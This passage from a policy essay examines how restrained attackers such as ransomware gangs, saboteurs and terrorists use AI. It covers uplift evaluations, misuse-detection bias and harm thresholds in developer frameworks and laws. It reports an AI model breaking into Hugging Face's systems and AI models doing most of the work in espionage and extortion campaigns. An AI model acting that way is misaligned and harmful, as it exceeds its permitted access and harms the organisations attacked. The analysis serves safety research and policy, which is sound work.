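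The campaign has not achieved its main aim either. According to The Insider, the IISS found no significant fall in military aid to Ukraine, and European defence spending rose by about 12% in both 2024 and 2025. But European governments have not found a reliable way to deter the attacks, and a government that faces few consequences for failure can keep trying.

### Ransomware gangs and essential services

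Ransomware gangs lock or steal an organization's data and demand payment. They also want to avoid police attention, so an attack that endangers the public can work against their interests.

In May 2021 the DarkSide gang attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days, and drivers rushed to buy petrol. DarkSide responded that it wanted to make money, not cause problems for society, and promised to check its partners' targets. The same month, the Conti gang attacked Ireland's health service. Conti soon handed over a free key to unlock the data, though it still threatened to publish patients' information. In December 2022 the LockBit gang apologized for an attack on a children's hospital in Toronto, provided a free key and said it had expelled the partner responsible.

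Giving up a ransom is better evidence of restraint than an apology, because it costs the gang money. But the gangs may only have wanted to avoid a police response, and LockBit's partners later attacked other hospitals. Like the leaders in Abrahms and Conrad's study, gangs that rent their software to partners cannot fully control the people who choose the targets.

A free decryption key may also come too late. Ireland's health service took months to recover. In 2020, attackers disabled a university hospital in Düsseldorf, apparently meaning to hit the university itself, and gave up the key when police told them they had hit a hospital. An ambulance had already taken a critically ill woman to a hospital farther away, where she died, although prosecutors could not show that the attack caused her death. The evidence linking an attack to a death is stronger for a 2024 attack on a company that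 ran blood tests for London hospitals. A hospital trust found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death.

Punishment can make a gang less restrained, as it can with armed groups. After the FBI disrupted the BlackCat gang in December 2023, its administrator lifted a ban on attacking hospitals. Two months later, the gang's attack on Change Healthcare, a major processor of US medical payments, left pharmacies across the country struggling to fill prescriptions.

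### What people have used AI for

The reports AI companies sometimes publish about banned users describe spies, criminals and propagandists far more often than people planning mass murder.

In the clearest espionage case, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations and had broken into a small number of them. The AI did 80–90% of the work. China denies sponsoring such attacks. In February 2026, Google reported that government-backed hackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia were using its Gemini model for tasks such as researching targets and writing deceptive messages.

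In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and threatened to publish it unless they paid. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The victims included healthcare providers and emergency services, so a purely financial motive did not keep the criminal away from essential services.

Influence operations have produced less obvious results. In 2025 Anthropic found a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media personas for clients with different political aims. Claude helped decide when each persona should comment on or share other people's posts. None of the content went viral, but the service seemed to prefer steady, unobtrusive contact with real users. Anthropic thought the operation resembled a state campaign but could not confirm that a government was involved.

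Terrorist groups have mostly used AI for propaganda. CSIS reports that Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan has been training its media staff to use AI since 2023 and has made fake news bulletins about attacks. At least one al-Qaeda affiliate has offered workshops on AI propaganda.

Evidence about attack planning varies in quality. *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, says that Islamic State members have asked AI for help with explosives, and cites the interviews with former Boko Haram members. In May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency alleged that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi had learned from YouTube and ChatGPT. Even if a court accepted this allegation, it would not show how much AI contributed, because the suspect had other sources of instruction. A Canadian school shooter allegedly consulted ChatGPT before an attack in February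 2026.

### The Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army special forces soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which caused minor injuries to seven other people.

Police found that he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. According to Breaking Defense, law enforcement called it the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him only publicly available information and had warned him against harmful or illegal activity.

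In notes on his phone, Livelsberger described the explosion as a "wake up call" and denied that it was a terrorist attack. He wrote that Americans pay attention only to spectacles and violence. He also wanted relief from the burden of the friends he had lost and the lives he had taken as a soldier.

Those notes could be self-serving, but other evidence supports them. A federal official said the device was less sophisticated than investigators would have expected from someone with his military experience, so he could probably have done much more harm if he had wanted mass casualties. He still accepted a serious risk to bystanders by causing an explosion outside a busy hotel. Like the Palm Springs bomber, he seems to have wanted attention more than deaths.

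The case is also weak evidence of uplift, because Livelsberger had years of military training and the chatbot may have saved him little more than time. An evaluator who counted it as AI-enabled mass-casualty terrorism would misjudge both his aims and the model's contribution.

### Where AI helps

Attackers who want disruption or deniability can benefit from several kinds of help.

| Kind of help | What the attacker gains | What limits the gain |
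|---|---|---|
| Scale | One person can run many accounts, scams or cyberattacks at once | More activity leaves more for investigators to find |
| Language | Fluent messages in languages the attacker does not speak | Fluent messages may still fail to convince anyone |
| Target research | Faster summaries of scattered public information | Much of it was already easy to find, and models make mistakes |
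| Persuasion | Messages suited to particular recruits, voters or victims | Most extremist propaganda fails |
| Concealment | False identities and text without the writer's usual habits | AI companies and investigators may still trace the user |

In the earlier choice model, most of this help would raise the success rate of attack C, which kills nobody. The model doesn't include the consequences of getting caught, which concealment would also reduce. A government that recruits saboteurs online could gain from all five kinds of help and have no use for a deadlier weapon.

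However, using AI can make an attack harder to deny. Investigators learned of the Las Vegas attacker's questions because he used an online service. An attacker who cares about secrecy may therefore prefer an open-weight model running on a private computer. CSIS counted nearly 369,000 text-generation models on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in May 2026. CSIS also expects investigators to use AI to help identify who carried out an attack.

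States may still be cautious about sharing advanced AI with groups they support. CSIS thinks sponsors prefer limited, deniable actions and might worry that a group would develop unexpected abilities. It expects sponsors to concentrate on propaganda, cyber disruption and targeted support, though the European cases show that a limited attack can still go badly wrong.

### Will the change be gradual?

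In the CSIS paper, Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Terrorist groups tend to be cautious about new technology because a failed experiment can waste scarce money, expose members to the police or embarrass the group. Complex attacks also require trust between members, which AI cannot supply. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore predict that AI will make less skilled attackers modestly more competent. OpenAI similarly reported in October 2025 that malicious users were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster.

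Breaking Defense argues that even this could kill many people. It compares the Boston Marathon bombing with the Oklahoma City bombing, and the San Bernardino shooting, which killed 14 people, with the 2015 Paris attacks, which killed 130. It attributes most of the difference within each pair to knowledge, planning and logistics, which AI could improve. But Islamic State sent a team to Paris, while a married couple carried out the San Bernardino attack, and a chatbot could have improved the couple's plan but not supplied more gunmen.

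*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* predicts that AI-assisted planning will probably increase both the number of attempted attacks and the share that succeed. It expresses less confidence that attacks will become more severe, because someone still has to carry them out in the physical world. These predictions concern the direction of change rather than its size, so they are compatible with Byman and Subrahmanian's view.

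Cyberattacks avoid many of these obstacles. An AI agent can carry out much of the attack itself, and the attacker may lose almost nothing if an attempt fails. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 already needed people for only a few important decisions, and Anthropic's later decision to withhold Mythos suggests rapid progress. State hackers and ransomware gangs have more money and technical skill than most terrorist groups, so the caution that Byman and Subrahmanian describe does not reliably predict how quickly they will adopt AI.

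Gradual change is therefore a reasonable forecast for bombings and shootings but not for cyber operations. Faster cyberattacks could also cause more accidental harm, even if AI makes each one more precise. Suppose a gang that tries to avoid hospitals launches 1,000 attacks a year and hits a hospital by mistake in 1% of them:

1,000 × 0.01 = 10 hospitals

If AI lets the gang launch 10,000 attacks and cuts its error rate to 0.2%, the number doubles:

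10,000 × 0.002 = 20 hospitals

The numbers are invented, but they show why restraint in choosing targets may not keep total harm down when attacks become much cheaper.

### Why detected misuse is a biased sample

Developers can monitor the models they run, but not models downloaded to private computers, which may appeal most to skilled attackers who want secrecy. Developers also choose which cases to publish. Police records are biased toward attackers who die or get caught, because investigators can examine their devices. The Las Vegas case is well documented partly because Livelsberger died at the scene and left notes explaining what he wanted.

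Some aims are also much easier to recognize than others. A request for help killing thousands of people is alarming in itself, but a saboteur might ask only for a translation or a summary of public information. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model, of whom 100 want mass deaths and 900 want disruption. If the developer detects half of those who want mass deaths but only 5% of the others, it will find:

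100 × 0.5 = 50 people who want mass deaths

900 × 0.05 = 45 people who want disruption

People who want mass deaths would make up 53% of detected cases but only 10% of misusers. Detected cases could instead understate their share if people planning mass killings were especially careful, or if the developer looked mainly for fraud and hacking. Nobody can work out how common each aim is from the published cases without knowing the detection rate for that aim.

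A company can also detect a user without knowing what that user will do. OpenAI banned the Canadian shooter's account over violent content in June 2025, about eight months before the attack. It considered contacting the police but decided the activity did not meet its threshold. Many other people who ask about violence are writing fiction, doing research or just curious. A count of banned accounts will therefore include some people who meant no harm and omit attackers whose requests looked ordinary.

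## How should capability evaluations represent restrained attackers?

Developers cannot tell from detected misuse how much a model would help each kind of attacker, so they also need tests. Test designers decide what the imagined attacker wants, often without writing it down.

### Where aims enter a test

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model would help a group close a port for a week without killing anyone. The group's aims could affect the test at five points.

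The scenario usually specifies a weapon as well as an attacker. If the scenario describes a group planning a biological attack, the evaluators have already made the group's most important decision. Participants told to cause as much damage as possible will also look for different information from participants playing people who believe that deaths would ruin their cause.

If judges use a scoring rubric that covers only feasibility, a plan to close a port could get the same score as a plan to kill its dockworkers.

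The comparison group normally attempts the same task with only the internet. This shows how much AI helps with that one attack, but without AI a restrained group might have chosen a different attack. It is fairer to compare the AI-assisted attack with the best option the restrained group already had.

Evaluators choose which outcome to measure, such as correct answers or completed tasks. These outcomes show ability, but not whether the attack would suit the attacker.

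The categories in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) leave out some restrained attackers. One category covers people with low or moderate skill seeking medium-impact chemical and biological weapons, and the other covers highly skilled people seeking high-impact biological weapons. A highly skilled person who chooses a less deadly weapon fits neither. They may need little help to make the weapon but could still want help to control its effects.

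### What RAND's teams were trying to do

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, describe the RAND study that found no significant uplift. They tested two chatbots from summer 2023, so the result is now history. Their design is still useful because they gave their teams four different sets of aims:

- A doomsday cult wants a global catastrophe.
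- A radical domestic group wants to draw attention to its cause.
- A terrorist faction wants to destabilize a region to help its political allies.
- A private military company wants to create conditions that favour an adversary's conventional military campaign.

Fifteen teams of three people had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to plan a biological attack. Twelve teams formed the main comparison. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a chatbot. Experts in biology and security scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility on a scale from 1 to 9, and the researchers combined the two scores:

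Viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

Plans from teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the plans was satisfactory. The study had too few teams to detect a difference much smaller than one point. Walsh (2024) argued that the study's limitations made it more useful for shaping future research than for reaching firm conclusions.

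The scenario seems to have mattered more than the chatbot. The three plans for the highest-scoring scenario averaged 4.22, and the three for the lowest averaged 2.69. That gap is about seven times the gap between teams with and without a chatbot. The experts considered the highest-scoring scenario the easiest biologically because its goals were relatively modest, and it was the only one that called for an agent that does not spread from person to person. In the lowest-scoring scenario, anything short of complete success counted as failure. Judging by the order in which the report lists the scenarios, the highest-scoring one probably involved the domestic group and the lowest-scoring one the doomsday cult.

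If modest aims are easier to achieve, then as models improve, they might become useful to attackers with limited aims before they become useful to those who want a catastrophe. But three plans per scenario are weak evidence that modest aims are easier, because the results also depended heavily on who was on each team. Two extra teams with the same scenario and chatbot produced the best and worst plans in the study, although the best one skipped a stage of review that had lowered other teams' scores.

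The judges scored how feasible each plan was. They did not score how many people it would kill, whether it would help the group's cause or whether the police would identify the attackers. Every team had to plan a biological attack. One team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario, and some teams pursued lesser aims because the assigned ones seemed unachievable.

Mouton and colleagues call this switch to lesser aims an "unhelpful" variation that future studies should remove, because it makes plans harder to compare. Removing it makes sense if a study only measures how much the chatbot helps with a fixed task. But real attackers also lower their ambitions or choose another weapon, so a study of restrained attackers should record these decisions.

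### A laboratory trial without an attacker

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site trial, which randomly assigned 77 novices to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants worked independently on five laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus.

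Only four people with chatbots and five without completed the three core tasks, so the trial could have missed a real effect. A later analysis pooled results across tasks and estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). People with chatbots also tended to get further through the tasks, even when they did not finish.

The trial cast participants as novices acquiring laboratory skills. It gave them technical goals instead of a cause or a target, and measured whether they achieved those goals. This is a good way to measure ability without inventing motives. But the result is mainly relevant to attackers who want to make a virus. Participants also worked openly in a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial could not measure how much AI would help someone who had to hide the work.

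*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a fourfold increase in accuracy. (This is not the Zhang who wrote the profiling taxonomy.) The study measured performance on written questions and computing tasks, which may explain why its effect was much larger than the one Hong and colleagues found. Neither study shows which attackers would benefit.

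Most of the people who answered the written questions were hourly staff who got no bonus for good answers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests using payment to imitate a malicious actor's motivation. A bonus might make participants as persistent as a real attacker, but a bonus for finishing also encourages them to finish by any means. To imitate restraint, evaluators would have to withhold the bonus from anyone whose plan broke the limits set by the group being imitated.

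### Who would use the capability?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that a capability score is only one part of a risk estimate. Risk assessors normally identify a hazard and estimate its frequency and consequences. Evaluators identify a hazard when they choose which capability to test. The score then helps them estimate frequency, because attackers are more likely to use a model that works reliably, although they also need a reason to use it.

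They list four such reasons: AI might make an attack cheaper, allow many attacks at once, reduce the skill required, or help the attacker get past existing defences. The impact then depends on who adopts the capability, what they want, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and how many more people can attack.

To show how this works, Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 technical questions that a hacker might ask an AI assistant. Three leading models from 2024 answered at least 90% of them, and their accuracy ranged from 33% to 55%. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate because the models mostly sped up known techniques and did not enable complete beginners to carry out whole attacks.

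The largely automated espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 has made that rating outdated. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had warned that more automation could quickly raise the risk. The campaign shows that evaluators need to update their estimates of adoption as often as their capability scores.

One objection is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt, so evaluators should test broadly and treat high scores as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that any risk framework will miss things, but argue that researchers have limited time and need a way to set priorities. As an example, they cite a decade of research on subtly altered images that fool image-recognition software. Thousands of papers discuss this threat, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of malicious actors using the technique to cause harm in a real system.

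Their reasons for adoption fit criminals better than militants. A separatist group might reject even a cheap and effective attack if carrying it out could lose the group supporters or a place in negotiations.

### Attacker profiles that leave out motive

Zhang's taxonomy, written for developers of open-weight models, turns an attacker's six capacities into a code. The code for the radicalized graduate researcher is:

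[S₂, P₃, C₁, I₂, F₁, T₄]

Here P₃ means some expertise in the field, F₁ means less than $1,000 and T₄ means one to six months. Zhang suggests testing this profile with planning tasks and expert participants, because the researcher already has much of the knowledge a novice would need from AI.

But the code would be the same whether the researcher wanted to kill thousands of people or only frighten them, so evaluators couldn't tell from the code that they need different tests.

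Zhang leaves out motive for a practical reason. The taxonomy covers capacities that would help someone cause harm, and Zhang wants evaluators to be able to check each level against observable criteria. The money levels are based on what past attackers spent, and the time levels partly on how long they planned. Aims would be much harder to put on a similar scale. However, Zhang recommends combining capability tests with cybersecurity methods that examine attackers' objectives, and notes that evaluators can add new attributes without disrupting the existing ones.

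The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists 19 attacker objectives for attacks on AI systems. An objective such as compromising communications describes what the attacker is trying to do, but not why. A useful description of an attacker's aims would give the reason for the attack and the harm the attacker would refuse to cause.

Zhang also proposes that developers publish their attacker profiles before testing, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial, and that an outside body check whether developers followed them. These steps would matter even more if profiles included attackers' aims, because a developer could otherwise look at the results and then decide that the most realistic attacker was the one the model had helped least.

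### Testing one model against several attackers

The following design combines Zhang's advance profiles and RAND's role-playing with the evidence on how attackers choose, but none of these sources proposes it. Evaluators would start by giving each profile an aim and a limit.

| Profile | Aim | Plans this attacker would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Mass killer | As many deaths as possible | Those that would kill few people |
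| Separatist movement | Disruption that puts pressure on a government | Those likely to kill civilians |
| State-backed saboteurs | Damage for which the sponsor can deny responsibility | Those that investigators could trace to the sponsor |
| Attention seeker | Publicity, with little concern for bystanders | Those that nobody would notice |

All four profiles would have the same skills, money and time, so any differences in the results would come from their aims. Evaluators would randomly assign each team to a profile, then give half the teams in each profile the same AI model and the other half only existing tools. Teams could choose among several kinds of attack or decide not to attack. To avoid producing real plans, evaluators could use an invented town, describe each attack only by its likely effects and have teams complete harmless substitute tasks.

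Experts would then give each plan four separate scores:

- **Deaths:** how many people the attack would probably kill
- **Disruption:** how many people would lose a service, and for how long
- **Controllability:** how likely the effects are to stay within the intended targets and scale
- **Risk of identification:** how likely investigators are to find out who was responsible

A single total could hide cases like attack N in the earlier example, which became less deadly but more attractive to a restrained group as control improved. Teams would also predict the four outcomes themselves, so evaluators could spot false confidence in the model's advice.

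Suppose 20 teams play each attacker profile with AI and 20 without it. Two mass-killer teams produce a workable plan both with and without AI, while the number of successful separatist teams rises from 5 without AI to 12 with it. Evaluators who tested only the mass killer would report no uplift, although the model more than doubled the separatists' success rate. If the experts expected civilian deaths from 3 of those 12 plans, the model would also have helped some teams plan attacks that broke their own limits.

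Because restraint can fail, evaluators should also test each restrained profile without its limit, as if the group had split or given up on negotiations. If the same model helped the group plan a much deadlier attack in this test, its developer should not rely on the group's restraint for safety. To estimate how many such groups exist and how likely they are to use AI, evaluators would also need the kind of information on adoption that Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend.

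### Conventional attacks or pandemics?

Developers also have to decide which attacks to test first. In a September 2026 Breaking Defense article, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US policy institute, argues that AI companies should give conventional threats about as much importance as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives, he says, and AI could make those attacks more effective.

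Brobst wants companies to hire experts in terrorism and conventional weapons, and to consider each threat's probability as well as its potential damage. He also wants them to strengthen safeguards around conventional weapons and to help the authorities identify suspicious accounts, even if no single conversation breaks the rules. He says companies have a selfish reason to act, since a major AI-enabled attack could lead to heavy-handed regulation.

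His proposal would bring tests closer to what most violent groups do. But he is mainly concerned with deadlier attacks, so a company could follow his advice and still overlook attackers who want disruption or deniability.

In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) want evaluators to determine whether a model makes large-scale biological harm more likely "regardless of human intent". Well-meaning scientists can cause an outbreak through a laboratory accident, so a model that made it easier to create pandemic pathogens would be dangerous even if nobody wanted a pandemic. A test of "bioweapons planning" could miss this danger.

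In the later journal version, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend testing capabilities rather than specific pathogens or threat scenarios. They would start with capabilities that could lead to pandemics in people, or similar outbreaks in animals or plants. Toxins and non-contagious diseases can kill many people, but their harm is self-limiting. They think testing a model for every possible biological misuse would take too much effort, and cite a National Academies panel that considered it futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states would misuse biology. They acknowledge that traditional biosafety gives more attention to smaller, more common risks.

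The possibility of accidents is a strong reason to test for pandemic capabilities without relying on any attacker profile, but a much weaker reason to ignore attackers' aims in tests of bombing or sabotage, where most of the danger comes from deliberate attacks. Pannu and colleagues write mainly about AI models trained on biological data and Brobst about general-purpose chatbots, so the two proposals are partly compatible and compete mostly for money and staff.

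Whether epidemics or conventional attacks should get more testing depends heavily on how many people want to cause a pandemic. Righetti's central estimate was that AI would add 12,000 expected epidemic deaths a year. To add as many deaths through conventional attacks, AI would have to more than triple the 2025 death toll from terrorism. If a tenth as many people wanted to cause a pandemic, AI would only have to raise that toll by about a fifth to match the epidemic deaths. A developer also needs to know how many deaths of each kind better testing could prevent, which these figures don't show.

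### Cost, secrecy and invented motives

Testing several profiles with human participants would be expensive. The main comparison in the RAND study allowed for up to:

12 teams × 3 people × 80 hours = 2,880 hours

A comparison of the same size for each of four profiles would take up to 11,520 hours and still detect only large differences. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they would need ten times as many teams to detect a difference as small as the one they observed. For four profiles, that would take 115,200 hours, or more than 50 years of full-time work, which is unrealistic to repeat for every new model.

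According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), existing uplift studies already have small samples, missing comparison groups and inconsistent methods. Dividing the same participants among more attacker profiles would make the results even less reliable.

A cheaper option is to run automated tests for every profile and save human trials for those where the model seems to make a difference. Zhang and colleagues found that chatbots working alone often outperformed novices who were using them, so automated tests may reveal help that novices would miss. But these tests can exaggerate the danger, since a model that answers questions well may be much less useful in a laboratory.

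The tests could themselves help attackers. A good test of deniability, for example, might produce a guide to avoiding the police. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, withheld a prompt about evading screening but judged the remaining tasks safe to publish, partly because they cover capabilities already described in public literature. Developers could similarly publish their profiles, scoring rules and overall results while keeping sensitive tasks and teams' plans private. Outsiders could not then fully check the tests, so an independent auditor should have access to the private material.

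Evaluators may also invent motives that no real attacker has. Mouton and colleagues wrote their own scenarios, although these resembled mass-casualty attacks in earlier research. They acknowledged that their participants might not have known enough to imitate real attackers. AI researchers who invent a separatist movement could easily end up with a stereotype. Evaluators should base each profile on what documented groups have done, including their warnings, internal orders and changes of target, and say how strong the evidence is.

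Nobody can know exactly how many deaths a group would accept, so evaluators should try several limits and report whether the results change. Mouton and colleagues wanted a wider range of scenarios to "narrow the chances of ever being too wrong", not to find the one correct prediction. Evaluators should also vary the attackers' aims for the same reason. If a restrained profile is unrealistic, adding a test based on it wastes time, but using it to justify dropping the test for mass killing could lead to deaths.

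## Should harm thresholds be raised, lowered or divided?

A test result changes what a developer does only if someone has decided in advance how much danger is too much. Companies generally choose which dangers to study by using a harm threshold, which specifies how bad an outcome has to be, for example in deaths or money lost. They then test their models against capability thresholds, which specify what a model has to be able to do.

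### The thresholds in December 2026

OpenAI has one set of thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which contains the company's own rules, and another in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how it complies with AI laws. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's framework are voluntary. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that policies like these served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Companies can use an EU code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

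| Text | What counts | Attacker assumed | Can disruption without deaths count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own rules | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Novices with basic technical training, or experts | Yes, through the money figure or the cyber thresholds |
| OpenAI's legal framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from one incident | Novices, experts and small organizations | Yes |
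| Anthropic's policy | No figure, but COVID-19 is the benchmark for new weapons | People with a basic technical background, or well-funded teams with recent PhDs | No, since its misuse thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons |
| Google's framework | Added expected harm at "severe scale" | For CBRN, people with low to medium resources | Yes, for severe cyberattacks |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, from one incident | Anyone who gets expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human oversight | Yes, but only if the model acts largely on its own |
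| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| EU code of practice | No figure, but four kinds of "systemic risk" | Malicious actors for whom AI makes an attack easier or more damaging | Yes, including attacks on infrastructure and large-scale manipulation |

None of these definitions depends on what the attacker wants, but their consequences differ. Under OpenAI's rules, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires openness. According to Anthropic, the law's requirements include publishing risk assessments and reporting serious incidents to the state within 15 days. A company that meets these requirements can release a model that poses a catastrophic risk.

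New York's legislators first passed the RAISE Act with a harm threshold of 100 people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU code gives more weight to disruption. Companies that follow it must report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but have longer to report a death.

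Some company thresholds also changed during 2026. In May, Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which now concerns a model that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. On December 2, Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current. OpenAI's rules date from April 2025, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting them because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices in late September.

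Capability thresholds can be hard to apply. After one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, some observers thought the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown software flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected systems. Fortune (2026) reported that nobody could be sure whether the flaws used in the break-in were severe enough to count. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that a different model, Astra, had reached the threshold.

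### Which real attacks would have counted?

Comparing the harm thresholds with past attacks shows how much disruption the thresholds exclude. Those attacks did not depend on AI, so the comparison assumes a similar attack in which a model played a material part.

In June 2017 NotPetya, malicious software that Western governments blame on Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Much of this was lost business, but the software also made the data on tens of thousands of computers unusable. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance, although such policies often cover lost income too. SB 53 counts intangible property, so the lost data might exceed $1 billion, but no public breakdown of the losses shows whether it did.

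The 2025 cyberattack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a UK non-profit that measures the cost of cyberattacks, estimated that it cost the British economy £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) and affected more than 5,000 organizations. Most of that cost was lost output, which does not obviously count as property damage. OpenAI's legal framework refers to "property damages or losses". A similar attack would qualify if that phrase includes any financial loss, but probably not if it means only lost property.

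| Attack | People harmed | Property damage | Wider economic loss | Would a similar attack with AI help count in California? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | No confirmed deaths | Lost data on tens of thousands of computers, with no agreed value | Most of a total above $10 billion | Only if the model acted largely on its own and property losses exceeded $1 billion |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | None reported | Little reported | About $2.5 billion | Probably not |
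| Change Healthcare, 2024 | No confirmed deaths | Little reported | About $3.1 billion for its parent company in 2024 | Probably not |
| London blood-testing company, 2024 | Contributed to one death | Little reported | About £33 million for the company | No |
| Manchester bomb, 1996 | More than 200 injured | Much of about £700 million (then about $1.1 billion) | The rest of that sum | No, unless the model acted largely on its own |
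| Tokyo subway, 1995 | 13 dead and 54 severely injured | Little reported | No reliable total | Yes, if the model gave expert-level help |

Only the Tokyo attack clearly fits the definition in California's SB 53. The law covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and people ran these cyberattacks. Criminals who used AI at every stage but made the main decisions themselves could cause any amount of damage without meeting the definition. The law also omits help with conventional explosives, so a bombing like the one in Manchester would not qualify even if it caused more than $1 billion in damage.

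Whether a threshold counts serious injuries or only deaths also affects which attacks meet it. The Tokyo attack killed or seriously injured 67 people, which is above California's threshold of 50, but it killed far fewer than the 50 in OpenAI's legal framework. OpenAI gives its figures as examples of severe harm, so it could still treat a similar attack as severe.

None of the six attacks comes close to the harm figures in OpenAI's rules. NotPetya would have had to cost about 20 times as much, and the JLR attack 80 times as much, to reach $200 billion, the smallest sum that could reasonably count as "hundreds of billions".

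California's figures and those in OpenAI's legal framework also apply to a single incident, so frequent small attacks never count as a catastrophe, whatever their combined losses. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint. If AI doubled the number of such crimes, the extra losses each year would exceed the cost of NotPetya, even though no single crime came close to $1 billion.

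### Keeping the worst-case threshold

A developer could keep the current high thresholds. This makes sense if at least a few attackers want a catastrophe, or if nobody can tell how many do. The best argument for it is that safety would then not depend on correctly judging attackers' intentions.

A high threshold also keeps restrictions narrow. Few people need help creating a new disease as dangerous as COVID-19, so a developer can refuse such requests without affecting most users. OpenAI says it set its figures high to ensure that the most severe risks get enough attention.

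But these figures leave out every attack in the table, even the most damaging. Developers can answer that they deal with smaller harms elsewhere. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, for instance, applies to models that remove obstacles to carrying out more attacks, without requiring a particular number of deaths. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but the company still withheld Mythos from general release. It also covers cyber offence in a separate framework it wrote to comply with SB 53.

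That answer is only partly convincing, because a company can usually change its other rules more easily. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI removed manipulation from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and said it would rely on its terms of service and monitoring. The company's 2026 legal framework, which has to cover the risks in the EU code, includes manipulation again, but OpenAI describes its approach there as exploratory. A worst-case threshold is worth keeping for epidemics, but it gives outsiders little assurance about harms below it.

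### Raising it because maximizers are rare

One argument for raising the thresholds is that very few attackers would use the most destructive help, as the evidence of restraint suggests. Safeguards burden every user, and they prevent fewer deaths if fewer people want to kill. Righetti's model partly supports this argument, because AI adds a tenth as many deaths in the model when intent is ten times rarer.

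However, Righetti already assumed that hardly anyone would try to start an epidemic. The evidence would lower the model's estimate only if it showed that such people are even rarer.

Intent might have to be much rarer before a safeguard stopped being worthwhile. On the earlier figures, preventing half of the deaths that AI adds is worth about $50 billion a year. A safeguard that did this for $1 billion a year would pay for itself unless intent were more than 50 times rarer than Righetti thinks.

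This does not justify every precaution, since a safeguard that cost $100 billion a year would fail the same test. Rarity can therefore justify dropping an expensive safeguard that prevents few deaths, but it does not by itself justify dropping safeguards against epidemics.

A developer can also relax an unnecessary restriction later, but nobody can undo the release of a contagious disease. And if attackers have been rare partly because the work was so hard, their past rarity would be a less reliable guide to future risk once removing the safeguards made that work easier.

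The case for a higher threshold is stronger for poisons that cannot spread. Several criminals with little education have killed five or more people with such poisons, so a model that gives basic information about a common one may add little danger. But this argument is about uplift, so it would hold even if poisoners were common.

### Using expected harm

A developer could set a limit on the expected harm that a model adds, as Google's framework already does in words, rather than on a fixed number of deaths. This assumes that attackers have different aims and that assessors can estimate roughly how common each aim is. A major advantage is that assessors can measure frequent small attacks and rare huge ones on the same scale.

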